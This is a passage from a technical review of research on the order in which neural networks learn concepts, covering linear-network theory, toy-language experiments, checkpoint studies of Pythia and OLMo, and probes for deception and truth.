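Both orders seem to follow from one principle, that a network first learns whatever correlates most strongly with its target. In a taxonomy, the broad distinctions usually have the larger singular values. In token prediction on the random hierarchy language, correlations are strongest for nearby patterns and weaken by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each further level.

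The principle holds, with two qualifications. One is that theories measure the order of learning differently, some in training steps and others in training examples. In a deep linear network, a correlation one tenth as strong takes about ten times as many training steps to learn, even with perfect data. In the random hierarchy model, it takes a hundred times as many examples, because sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of their number.

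The other, more serious amendment restricts the principle to patterns that the network can already compute. When the task is to classify texts, the symbols just below the class label correlate with it most strongly, but the network can't learn them first because it can't recognise them until it has grouped the synonyms underneath. Some patterns also have no correlation until the network combines them, as in the version of the language with equal frequencies, and then the principle can't be used to predict when the network will learn them.

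How much of this is proved depends on the setting:

| Setting | Order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | Strongest mode first | Proved for small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs |
| Random hierarchy model, predicting tokens | Lowest level first | Correlations calculated; that training follows them is an assumption, supported by experiments |
| A single neuron | Averages, then covariances, then the rest | Derived with an approximate expansion |
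| Deep image and language networks | Simple statistics first | Conjecture, supported by experiments |

A general version of these theories is still a conjecture. Biderman and colleagues note that even the known biases towards simplicity aren't straightforward generalisations of one another. They suggest that the underlying preference might be for patterns that occur disproportionately often, which in natural data also tend to be simple. Frequency is related to correlation but isn't the same, since a word like "the" can be very common and still be little help in predicting most of what follows.

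### When a model would learn about deception

A man in a story might read a letter and burn it, then tell his sister two pages later that no letter came. A model can recognise the lie only by connecting the two scenes, because nothing in the later sentence reveals it.

Deception is a broad concept that covers fraud, bluffing at cards, espionage and false excuses. If these have similar effects on the words that follow, such as making mentions of suspicion, discovery and anger more likely, then training on each strengthens the same distinction, and the linear theory predicts that the network learns the concept early. If they have as little in common as pieces of furniture do, the concept's breadth doesn't make the network learn it sooner.

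The length of the context has the opposite effect. If the Shakespeare exponent held in general, noticing a connection ten times as far away would take about 630 times as much text. This figure isn't a forecast for a modern language model, because the exponent varies with the text and the tokens, and it describes average correlations. A discovered lie may affect the rest of a story far more than an average word does. Determining which effect is stronger would require measuring how much a hidden lie changes the text after it, and neither theory gives that number.

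The theories suggest that a model will learn two concepts related to deception at different points in training. It should soon represent that a text is about deception, because words such as "lied", "fraud" and "pretended" mark the topic locally. It should learn to recognise a lie without such markers later. A probe trained on texts full of these words could detect the early concept and lead researchers to think they had dated the later one. A better test would use identical sentences whose truth depends on the preceding text. For example, "No letter came" is a lie if the man saying it burned the letter, but true if the postman lost it.

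## Experiments that train small models from scratch

Natural text doesn't come with a list of its categories, so it is hard to check whether a network trained on it learns them in the predicted order. Researchers have therefore trained small models on data whose structure they know, usually because they built it. Most of these models learned broad categories before narrow ones. But the data often contained more evidence for the broad categories, and when researchers varied the strength of the evidence directly, the models learned the categories with stronger evidence first.

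### A language of nested word categories

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language whose sentences contain one word from each of four 40-word categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. N, P and Q are split into halves, and P and Q are split again into quarters. Words from the first half of N occur only with words from the first halves of P and Q, and words from each quarter of P occur only with words from the matching quarter of Q. The words have no meaning, so a model can learn their categories only from the words around them. A filler word at the start or end of each sentence stops the model from relying on fixed positions.

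They trained a tiny transformer, with one layer, one attention head and four numbers per word, for 150,000 steps. At every thousandth step they took the four numbers for each P and Q word, compressed them to two with a second small network, and plotted the words as points. Clusters appeared in this order:

| Level | Size of category | Clusters visible by step |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 40 words | 24,000 |
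| Halves | 20 words | 69,000 |
| Quarters | 10 words | 134,000 |

These dates come from looking at plots of a single run. As a check, the researchers trained 100 more models, gave them the first three words of unseen sentences, and added up the probabilities for all Q words, for the correct half and for the correct quarter. The total for Q rose first and the total for the quarter last. This is weaker support than it looks, because every word in the quarter is also in the half and in Q, so the totals could have risen together but never in the opposite order.

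The ranking of individual words is better evidence. After 15,000 steps, one model's 40 most probable next words were exactly the 40 Q words, but it ranked some words from the wrong quarters above words from the right one, even though those combinations never appeared in training. That model had learned Q as a whole before learning its quarters.

The grammar may explain why the halves come first. Either the N word or the P word is enough to predict which half of Q the next word comes from, but only the P word is enough to predict the quarter. For a linear model that predicts the Q word from those two words, the singular value for the halves is √2 times the one for the quarters, so the theory of deep linear networks would also predict that the halves come first. The researchers repeated the experiment with all six orders of M, N and P, but Q always came last, so the N and P words always preceded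 it. To test whether breadth matters in itself, they would need a grammar in which the finer distinctions have the larger singular values.

### Generalising before memorising

A model might also memorise sentences first and find the categories only later. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott tested this in a follow-up, *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), with a language of 60 words in six categories. They measured minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a sentence, in bits. This is $6\log_2 60 = 35.4$ bits for a model that has learned nothing, and $1 + 6\log_2 10 = 20.9$ bits for one that has learned the grammar but not which sentences were in the training data.

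In all three model sizes, the figures for training and unseen sentences at first fell together towards 20.9. The two larger models later began to predict training sentences better than unseen ones, and the largest became much worse at predicting unseen sentences.

These models generalised first, but they had little more to gain from memorising the data. Learning the grammar saves 14.5 bits per sentence. A model that had perfectly memorised the million training sentences would need $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 = 19.9$ bits per sentence, which saves only one bit more than learning the grammar. In a language with many exceptions, memorising would save more and might start earlier.

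### Verb classes and single verbs

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about children. Abstraction-first accounts hold that children form general categories early (or are born with some) and use them to learn particular words. This would explain why young children can understand invented verbs from the structure of a sentence, and why they say things like "you can't happy me". Exemplar-first accounts hold that children store phrases they have heard and gradually form general patterns by comparing those phrases. This fits evidence that young children often use a verb only in combinations they have already heard.

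Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked which account better describes GPT-2 small. They used checkpoints that another group had released, from training on ordinary web text, so they had a known set of verb classes but no control over the data. They collected real sentences and cut them off before a noun, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the". After a verb of motion the next word is probably a place, while after "gave the money to the" it is probably a recipient. For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over its sentences. They then compared the averages $A$ and $B$ for two verbs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

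$$D(A,B) = \frac12\sum_x A(x)\log_2\frac{A(x)}{M(x)} + \frac12\sum_x B(x)\log_2\frac{B(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{A+B}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the model makes the same predictions after both verbs and 1 if the predictions have no words in common. For example, suppose "family" and "airport" were the only possible words. If their probabilities were 60% and 40% after one verb and the reverse after the other, the divergence would be 0.03. With 90% and 10%, it would be 0.53.

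The model has learned something about individual verbs if "give" and "sell" start to diverge, and something about the class if "give" differs more from the motion verbs than from other giving verbs. For giving and motion verbs, the difference between classes appeared 50 steps before the differences within a class. For a second pair of classes, which included verbs like "talk" and "spray" followed by "with", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class then kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

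A lead of 50 steps in one pair of classes and none in the other is weak evidence that classes come first, though it does count against the idea that they come last. A comparison with simple word counts strengthens the case. Jian and Manning counted which words occurred near each verb in the same text and tracked the divergences as the counts grew. The giving verbs diverged from one another before the classes separated, so the text alone doesn't force a class-first order. But raw counts are a crude version of the exemplar-first account, which also lets learners draw analogies between stored examples.

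The model also learned different constructions in sequence, each starting fairly abruptly, and the order was the same in three runs with different random seeds. Before step 100, it began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't. The verb classes followed after step 100. Relative clauses came later, at around step 950 for verbs like "talk" and step 1,900 for giving verbs. (In "the person that they sold the land to", nothing needs to follow "to", whereas in "the person thinks that they sold the land to", a noun must.) Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order could simply reflect how common each construction is. The model generalised across the verbs in a class, but the gap between steps 950 and 1,900 shows that it didn't learn relative clauses as one pattern for all verbs.

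Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found a more gradual process in a model of the same size, trained on text meant to resemble what English-speaking children encounter up to about age 12. They looked for a direction in the model's activity that marks a displaced phrase, such as "who" in "Who did the teacher like?", and measured how much changing the activity along that direction shifted the log odds of the next token. For questions, the shift grew from about 1 after a million tokens to about 3 after ten million and 10.6 after a hundred million. When they applied the direction from questions to sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", the shift at the end of training was 6.2, compared with 9.8 for a direction found on such sentences.

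The model could therefore use the concept in both constructions, but its representations of the concept in the two were only partly aligned. This is compatible with the abrupt starts that Jian and Manning reported, because a model's predictions can begin to change long before any single direction has a strong effect on them. The model also needed far more text than children do. Desai and Nair cite evidence that children are sensitive to such dependencies by about 18 months, well before they have heard ten million words.

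### Categories in word statistics

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, connected the learning of word categories to the singular value decomposition. They start from a table $S$ with a row for each of $V$ words and a column for each context, meaning the text so far. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average:

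$$\tilde S = \left(I - \tfrac1V \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)S$$

The paper treats the modes of $\tilde S$ as candidates for concepts. In an example where the words are "canary", "salmon", "oak" and "rose", and the contexts are phrases such as "the organism that moves is", the subtraction removes the mode for all living things. The strongest remaining mode, with strength √3, separates animals from plants.

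With squared error and small initial weights, a network learns the strongest of these modes first, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. Language models train with a different loss, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis have experimental evidence, but no proof, that the same order holds there. They trained a two-layer transformer on a small set of sentences about organisms. By epoch 20 it distinguished animals from plants, and between epochs 40 and 200 it learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water. The hierarchy was already in the data, as it was with the nested grammar.

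A mode doesn't have to match a concept people have a name for. In simplified samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, individual modes were mostly uninterpretable. Recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or months, appeared when the researchers sorted words by their combined signs on the five to seven strongest modes. A familiar concept may therefore depend on several modes that the network learns at different times, in which case it doesn't emerge at a single point in training.

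Their theory also covers a case in which a network learns a narrow distinction before a broad one because the narrow one involves more frequent examples. The training data contains four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The singular value is about 3.2 (√10) for telling the two common digits apart, about 2.3 for telling common digits from rare ones, and 1 for telling the two rare digits apart. An image network trained on such data separated the common digits by step 13, while still misclassifying the rare ones. It began to recognise the rare digits by about step 30 and told them apart last.

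*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives a formula for the weights of transformers early in training on natural text, and finds that the weights of practical transformers match it.

### Changing the strength of a concept

A more direct way to separate breadth from strength is to use concepts that are equally broad and make one of them stronger. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with diffusion models that draw coloured shapes. Training covered three of the four combinations of two colours and two sizes, leaving out small blue circles. For each concept $z_i$, they defined the concept signal as

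$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

where $G$ is the process that turns concept values into an image. The signal for colour is therefore large if red and blue objects have very different pixels. When the researchers increased the colour contrast, the models learned colour in fewer steps, and a larger difference in size had the same effect on learning size. The order depended on these settings, although neither concept is more general than the other.

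The experiment also showed that a model could be able to produce a new combination but fail to do so when asked. For much of training, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to a combination the model had already seen. From about step 6,000, the researchers could get small blue circles in all five runs by adding the component for "blue" to the model's internal activity. Ordinary requests worked only from about step 8,000, and in some runs they never did. In a similar test on photographs of faces, a model trained for two million steps never produced women with hats on request, but it did when the researchers changed its internal activity.

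The concepts were usable before the models expressed them in the new combination, the reverse of what She and colleagues found for anger in CrystalCoder. Asking for a more intense blue worked about as early as changing the models' internal activity, so their weak response to the normal request may explain part of the delay. The results come mainly from toy images with two or three independent concepts, and Park, Okawa and colleagues note that real concepts are often hierarchical or depend on relations between things.

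### Training on eight labels

Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested how much image networks learn from broad distinctions alone. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, they trained networks from scratch on about a million photographs, using either the usual 1,000 labels or between 2 and 64 coarse ones. To make eight labels, they took the three directions along which the photographs varied most in the representations of CLIP, an existing network, and split the photographs at the median of each.

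The finished networks were compared with 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. The network trained with eight labels agreed with people better than the one trained with 1,000 labels for 82% of 1,854 kinds of object. It also did better than every large pretrained model tested, including CLIP itself. Even networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs did better than the 1,000-label network trained on the full set.

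Coarse labels aren't enough on their own. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixels matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. Networks trained on labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, matched human judgements better than those trained on the 1,000 labels only when there were at least ten WordNet labels. The CLIP labels also carry over some of what CLIP learned from a large collection of captioned images, even though each label contains at most three bits. This can't fully explain their advantage, because networks trained on eight labels based on whether things are natural, small or usually indoors also did better than those trained on the 1,000 labels, though by a smaller margin than with the CLIP labels.

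This experiment compares training tasks and doesn't show the order in which any network learned its concepts. If a network with 1,000 labels also learns the broad distinctions first, its agreement with human judgements might peak partway through training, before the finer distinctions have fully formed. Measuring that agreement at saved checkpoints would test this.

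## Tracking concepts through the checkpoints of open language models

Researchers who train a small model themselves can save it as often as they like, but for larger language models they depend on the checkpoints that developers publish. In the Pythia models, most features begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and simple features tend to form before complex ones. There is much less evidence on whether these models also learn broad meanings before narrow ones.

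### Which models have checkpoints

Most of this research uses Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Each step covers about two million tokens. This spacing is fine enough to date events within the first 1% of training. But there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so an event "around step 1,000" could have happened almost anywhere from step 512 to step 2,000.

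The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are trained on far more text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for OLMo 3, which helps researchers study changes late in training. However, their first released checkpoints come too late to show early changes. For this reason, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, could not see the start of grammatical learning in OLMo 3. Neighbouring checkpoints can also differ erratically. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared 30 checkpoints of a smaller OLMo model and found a general trend in its word representations, but the trend was not consistent from one checkpoint to the next.

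LLM360 has also published checkpoints of CrystalCoder, the model in which She and colleagues tested steering, and a group of Swiss institutions has published checkpoints of the multilingual Apertus models. The detailed studies of features over training have not used either set, so nearly everything known about the first few thousand steps comes from Pythia.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

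A sparse dictionary fitted to one checkpoint can't easily be compared with one fitted to the next, because even two dictionaries for the same checkpoint have many entries that don't match. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, got round this with a crosscoder, which covers all the checkpoints at once. For each token of text, it takes the activity $a^t$ from every checkpoint $t$ and computes one shared list of feature activations $f$. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activity from that list:

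$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E^t a^t + b\Big) \qquad \hat a^t = D^t f + b^t$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder $E^t$ and decoder $D^t$, with one decoder direction per feature. The direction for "plural subject" can therefore rotate during training while the feature keeps the same index.

The length of that direction, the decoder norm, measures how strong the feature is at a given checkpoint. Training penalises the crosscoder for reconstruction errors and for each feature it uses, in proportion to the feature's activation times its decoder norm. If the model at step 256 doesn't yet distinguish plural subjects, a long "plural subject" direction for that checkpoint would increase both penalties, so training shrinks it towards zero.

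Ge and colleagues checked this by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature is active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms, so features with larger norms tended to be easier for the probes to detect. Because the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, the check doesn't show that a feature corresponds to the concept it is named after.

A crosscoder can also split one concept into several features that appear at different stages of training. In the largest dictionary, three features responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training. Anyone following just one of them would conclude that the model had gained the concept and then lost it. Ge and colleagues found this splitting mainly in features that are active very often, and it got worse as dictionaries grew.

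### The turn at step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

Some features existed in the random starting weights. They dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, some abruptly and some gradually. Once formed, most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, which is nearly the maximum, since a feature that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears is present at 21 of the 32.

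Most features' directions also changed around step 1,000. Their directions before that step were nearly at right angles to those after it, and from then on they rotated only gradually. Ge and colleagues found the same two-part pattern in Pythia-160M models with two other random starts and in a GPT-2 model, and the pattern didn't depend on which text they used for the crosscoder.

To find out which features came first, they used simple rules to identify three types in the 6.9-billion-weight model. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular word, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features respond when a word occurs for the second time and help the model predict that the same word will follow it as the first time. Context-sensitive features stay active through much of a particular kind of passage. Induction and context-sensitive features mostly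 appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

That order makes sense for induction, because the model needs information about which word preceded which before it can repeat the pattern. It is less clear for features in general. Ge and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the training step at which each feature was strongest. The correlation was 0.31, which is unlikely to be chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when features were strongest.

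They also traced which features help the model complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are" instead of "is". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features marking the end of phrases like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen of the tens of thousands of features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those few dozen largely preserved it.

### From word frequencies to features

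The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of the later features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the model is then mostly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Its predictions quickly came to match both sets of frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach with these frequencies alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase.

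They looked for the same change in how features share the available space. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ at some checkpoint and $\hat d_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

This measure is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and 1/2 for each of two equally strong features that share a direction. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, it ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think the starting features get squeezed together to make room for new ones.

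Wang and colleagues found that the predictions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model were closest to plain token frequencies at step 256, and those of the one-billion-parameter model at step 128. Both models' predictions then moved away from these frequencies, but probes could still read a token's frequency from the models' activations long afterwards.

### Which features matter for grammar

A feature's decoder norm shows how strong it is but not whether it affects what the model writes. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured that effect on subject–verb agreement. They estimated how much switching off a feature would raise the log probability of the wrong verb relative to the right one. If this effect is $I_c$ at checkpoint $c$, the feature's relative effect there is

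$$R_c = \frac{|I_c|}{\sum_{c'}|I_{c'}|}$$

The crosscoders had 16,384 features, and most were trained on three checkpoints at a time, so a feature that matters equally at all three has a relative effect of one third at each. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The table gives the relative effects of five features at three checkpoints.

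| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and fragments. It later shifted toward features for whole classes of words, and these features kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. A similar shift took longer in OLMo-1B, where features for classes such as plural job titles were still emerging during training up to three trillion tokens.

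In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features for single languages gave way to shared ones during training. At 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for main verbs in English only. By the end of training, the features that mattered most for grammatical agreement overlapped much more across English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, although the overlap dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens before it rose. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation.

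The relative effect uses absolute values, so a feature that pushes the model towards the wrong verb counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right verb. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. The descriptions in the table are the researchers' own readings of the texts that activate each feature most, and early features were often hard to interpret at all. The shift from fragments to word classes is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a fairly small number of labelled features.

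### Physics before history?

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, followed features for academic subjects through 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They used about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions and a small dictionary of 512 entries, only one of which could be active for each question. After another language model labelled the entries, the researchers matched the labels to nine subjects, such as physics and law, and measured the share of entries active at each checkpoint.

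The share was below 3% for the first 1,000 steps. It rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points, rose by 55.9 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%. Entries for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

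The dictionary came from the final checkpoint only, so it measures how closely earlier activity resembles the final model's. These dates therefore don't establish when the model learned the subjects. A concept that the model already had along a different direction would look absent. Ge and colleagues found in other Pythia models that most directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to later ones, which could explain much of the flat start. The fall of 31.8 points could also come from directions that moved away and back, without any loss of knowledge.

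The subject labels are also loose. The physics entries include "Mathematical Problem Solving", and the history entries include "Comparative Analysis". A model has learned no physics in its first few training steps, so early activity in the physics entries must come from something simpler, perhaps the digits and symbols in the questions.

### When the output lags behind

Many dates in this literature come from a model's predictions, and those depend on more than its activity. The last step of a language model is a matrix called the unembedding, or readout, which has one row of numbers for each token. If $h$ is the activity in the last layer and $w_v$ is the row for token $v$, the token's score is $h\cdot w_v$. If these have become $h'$ and $w'_v$ by a later checkpoint, the change in the score is the sum of a part due to the activity and a part due to the readout:

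$$(h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

A model can therefore start giving the right answer because its activity changed, because its readout changed, or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by combining one checkpoint's activity with another's readout. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Combining the same activity with the final model's readout makes "are" more probable.

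By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. It stayed at chance even when the step-512 activity was combined with the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint. The activity therefore already contained the information, but not along a direction those readouts could use. Improving the readout alone would not have been enough at that point, because the activity also had to change.

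The readout lagged more clearly behind the activity in predicting ordinary text. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's activity at step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, a large amount, and applying it to the activity at step 512 lowered the loss by 0.15 nats.

He and colleagues also trained four small models that differed only in their learning rates. The readout's features typically peaked at step 32 instead of 64 when the readout learned four times as fast as normal, and at step 128 when it learned four times as slowly. With the slower readout, the model's outputs also took longer to catch up with what a probe could read. The final losses were almost the same, so the same behaviour can appear at different steps in two training runs that produce models about equally good at predicting text.

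This objection applies to dates based on outputs, such as Jian and Manning's dates for verb classes, and to Bayazit and colleagues' relative effects, which use the probabilities of verbs. It doesn't directly affect probes or decoder norms, because both use activity from before the readout. It matters mainly in the first few thousand steps, since later activity works best with the readout from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one.

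The readout dates also complicate the idea of a statistical phase that ends at step 1,000:

| Event | Pythia model | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions closest to plain token frequencies | 1B | 128 |
| Probe reads subject number almost perfectly | 6.9B | 512 |
| Typical word category readable from the readout | 1B | 512 |
| Readout reorganises most | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512–1,600 |
| Most crosscoder features begin to form | 160M, 6.9B | about 1,000 |
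| The learning rate finishes its initial rise | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 1,430 |

Probes could already detect grammatical number and many word categories by the time most crosscoder features began to form. The model therefore learns more than frequencies in the early phase. A probe is trained with labels and can find a distinction spread across many features, even if no single feature matches it.

The timing of the change around step 1,000 may also depend partly on how Pythia was trained. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and in Pythia this increase ends at step 1,430, during the period when the readout changes most. In He and colleagues' small models, halving the length of the increase did not change when the readout's features appeared, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. In OLMo 2 7B, the readout changed most between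 steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of a longer run, although this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

### What a rising probe score leaves out

Because a readable concept may not help the model predict text, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the loss's pull on the activity lies along a concept's directions. If a concept occupies $k$ of the $d$ dimensions and receives a share $\pi$ of the total squared gradient, they calculate

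$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

Their probes for parts of speech in Pythia-410M use 15 of 1,024 dimensions, so 15 random directions would receive about 1.5% of the gradient. A share of 6% would therefore score 2. They subtract the score for a control task with random labels to get the Concept Energy.

This energy had more than one peak in about 45% of the curves (one per concept and layer), sometimes after the probe's score had levelled off. The loss can apparently keep acting on a concept long after a probe can read it, so there may be no single point in training when the model learns the concept. Like the probe's score, though, this measure doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

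Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested more directly what models use, at eight checkpoints of seven models. They split each model's activity into components, kept some of them, and ran the model on the result. Rebuilding the activity well took a median of 73% of the components, but preserving the model's predictions took only 6.6%. Keeping that smaller share reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, even though the rebuilt activity missed nearly all the variation in the original.

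This is a problem for crosscoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations. Many of their features may describe variation that barely affects the output, and we can infer little about what the model can do from when such a feature forms. Bernas and colleagues compare whole sets of components rather than individual ones, so despite the paper's title, they don't estimate when any particular concept becomes sufficient.

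### Does grammar come before meaning?

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The models began to give the correct forms higher probability before 100 million tokens of training, or about step 50, and the difference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. Their representations of the same words started moving towards their final state only well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion.

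But similarity to the final state doesn't measure meaning, because a representation can group animals together correctly and still rotate for the rest of training. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found that the vectors Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B store for each word came to match measures of both meaning and grammar early on. Common words and function words such as "the" reached their final vectors sooner than rarer words, which kept some trace of their random starting points.

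He and colleagues measured more directly when meanings emerge. They trained probes to recognise each of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the readout. In Pythia-160M, the probes could recognise all 35 by step 1,000, and for 33 of them recognition improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Word length, frequency and similar properties didn't explain the result. The late settling that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence that meaning emerges late.

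### Complexity is not breadth

The evidence that models learn features in order of increasing complexity is reasonable but modest. It includes the late induction features, the weak correlation with complexity ratings and the shift from word fragments to word classes. It doesn't show that models learn broad meanings before narrow ones. On Ge and colleagues' complexity scale, a feature for one specific word scores 1 and a feature for a class of words scores 2, so a feature for "robin" would count as simpler than one for birds in general. Learning the simpler feature first would mean going from narrow to broad.

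The shift in Pythia-1B from "woman" to plural nouns for people is probably not the same reversal, though it looks similar. Every token starts with its own random vector, so a model doesn't have to learn to tell words apart, and features for single words can exist before training begins. The theory of deep linear networks also gives each item its own input from the start, and predicts a broad-to-fine order in what the network then learns about the items.

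Some evidence suggests that broad distinctions leave stronger patterns in text than fine ones. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words appear together less often the further apart they are in WordNet's hierarchy. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance and always decreases with it, the strongest patterns in the word statistics separate broad branches, and weaker ones separate finer branches. With the decay they fitted for organisms, a tree of seven words gives a strength of 2.7 for plants versus animals and 1.8 for birds versus fish. If language models learned these patterns as a deep linear network does, they would learn the broad split first. Nava and Wyart found matching patterns in a finished Gemma model, but this doesn't show the order in which the model learned them.

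In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added an invented hierarchy to the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints. The hierarchy contained eight made-up things, which shared more properties the closer they were in the tree. After this training, the researchers could reconstruct the whole tree from the activity of OLMo 2 1B. Checkpoints of Pythia-160M and OLMo 2 1B that had already trained on more ordinary text also generalised new facts along the tree more strongly. Comparing the trees before and after training shows that the model learned the hierarchy, but it doesn't show which branches formed first.

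The evidence is better for image networks. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compared broad categories with random groupings of the same classes, because a task with fewer possible answers might be easier regardless of what the groups mean. One network took 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy on a set of broad categories, and 64 epochs to do so on the matching random groupings.

Breadth may also matter less for the concepts developers want models to follow in their writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured when models began to respond to 1,270 such criteria, including "active voice" and "provide context". Concepts with many synonyms emerged no later than compact ones once exposure was taken into account, and when a concept emerged was unrelated to how often its name occurred in the training text. However, having many synonyms isn't the same as being general, and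 a text can provide context without containing the phrase "provide context".

The 35 categories that He and colleagues studied can't settle the question either, because they are all about equally general. A direct test would need nested categories, such as animals, birds and songbirds, matched for frequency and compared with random groupings at each checkpoint. Even that test might be inconclusive, because a broad category could form before a narrow one without any checkpoint between them. In Pythia-1B, the 35 categories became readable between steps 128 and 2,000, a period with only five checkpoints.

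## When models come to separate true statements from false ones

By step 1,000, probes can tell nouns for animals from other nouns in Pythia models. True statements are harder to tell from false ones, because no word marks a statement as true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" differ only in the country, and "Japan" occurs in many true statements. To separate the two, a model has to know where Paris is. To represent truth in general, it also has to represent the truth of a statement about Paris in the same way as the truth of a statement about Churchill. Researchers have studied truth more than any other concept that matters for safety, partly because a probe for it might reveal when a model writes something that contradicts what it has learned.

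### Why predicting text might reward it

Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to label statements as true or false, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training indirectly rewards telling them apart. According to its truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that has recognised the first falsehood can better predict the second.

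They tested this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked certainly false. If these were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both false would be 0.00044, but it was 0.0009. Finding one false event in an article therefore roughly doubles the chance that another event in it is false, from about 2% to about 4%.

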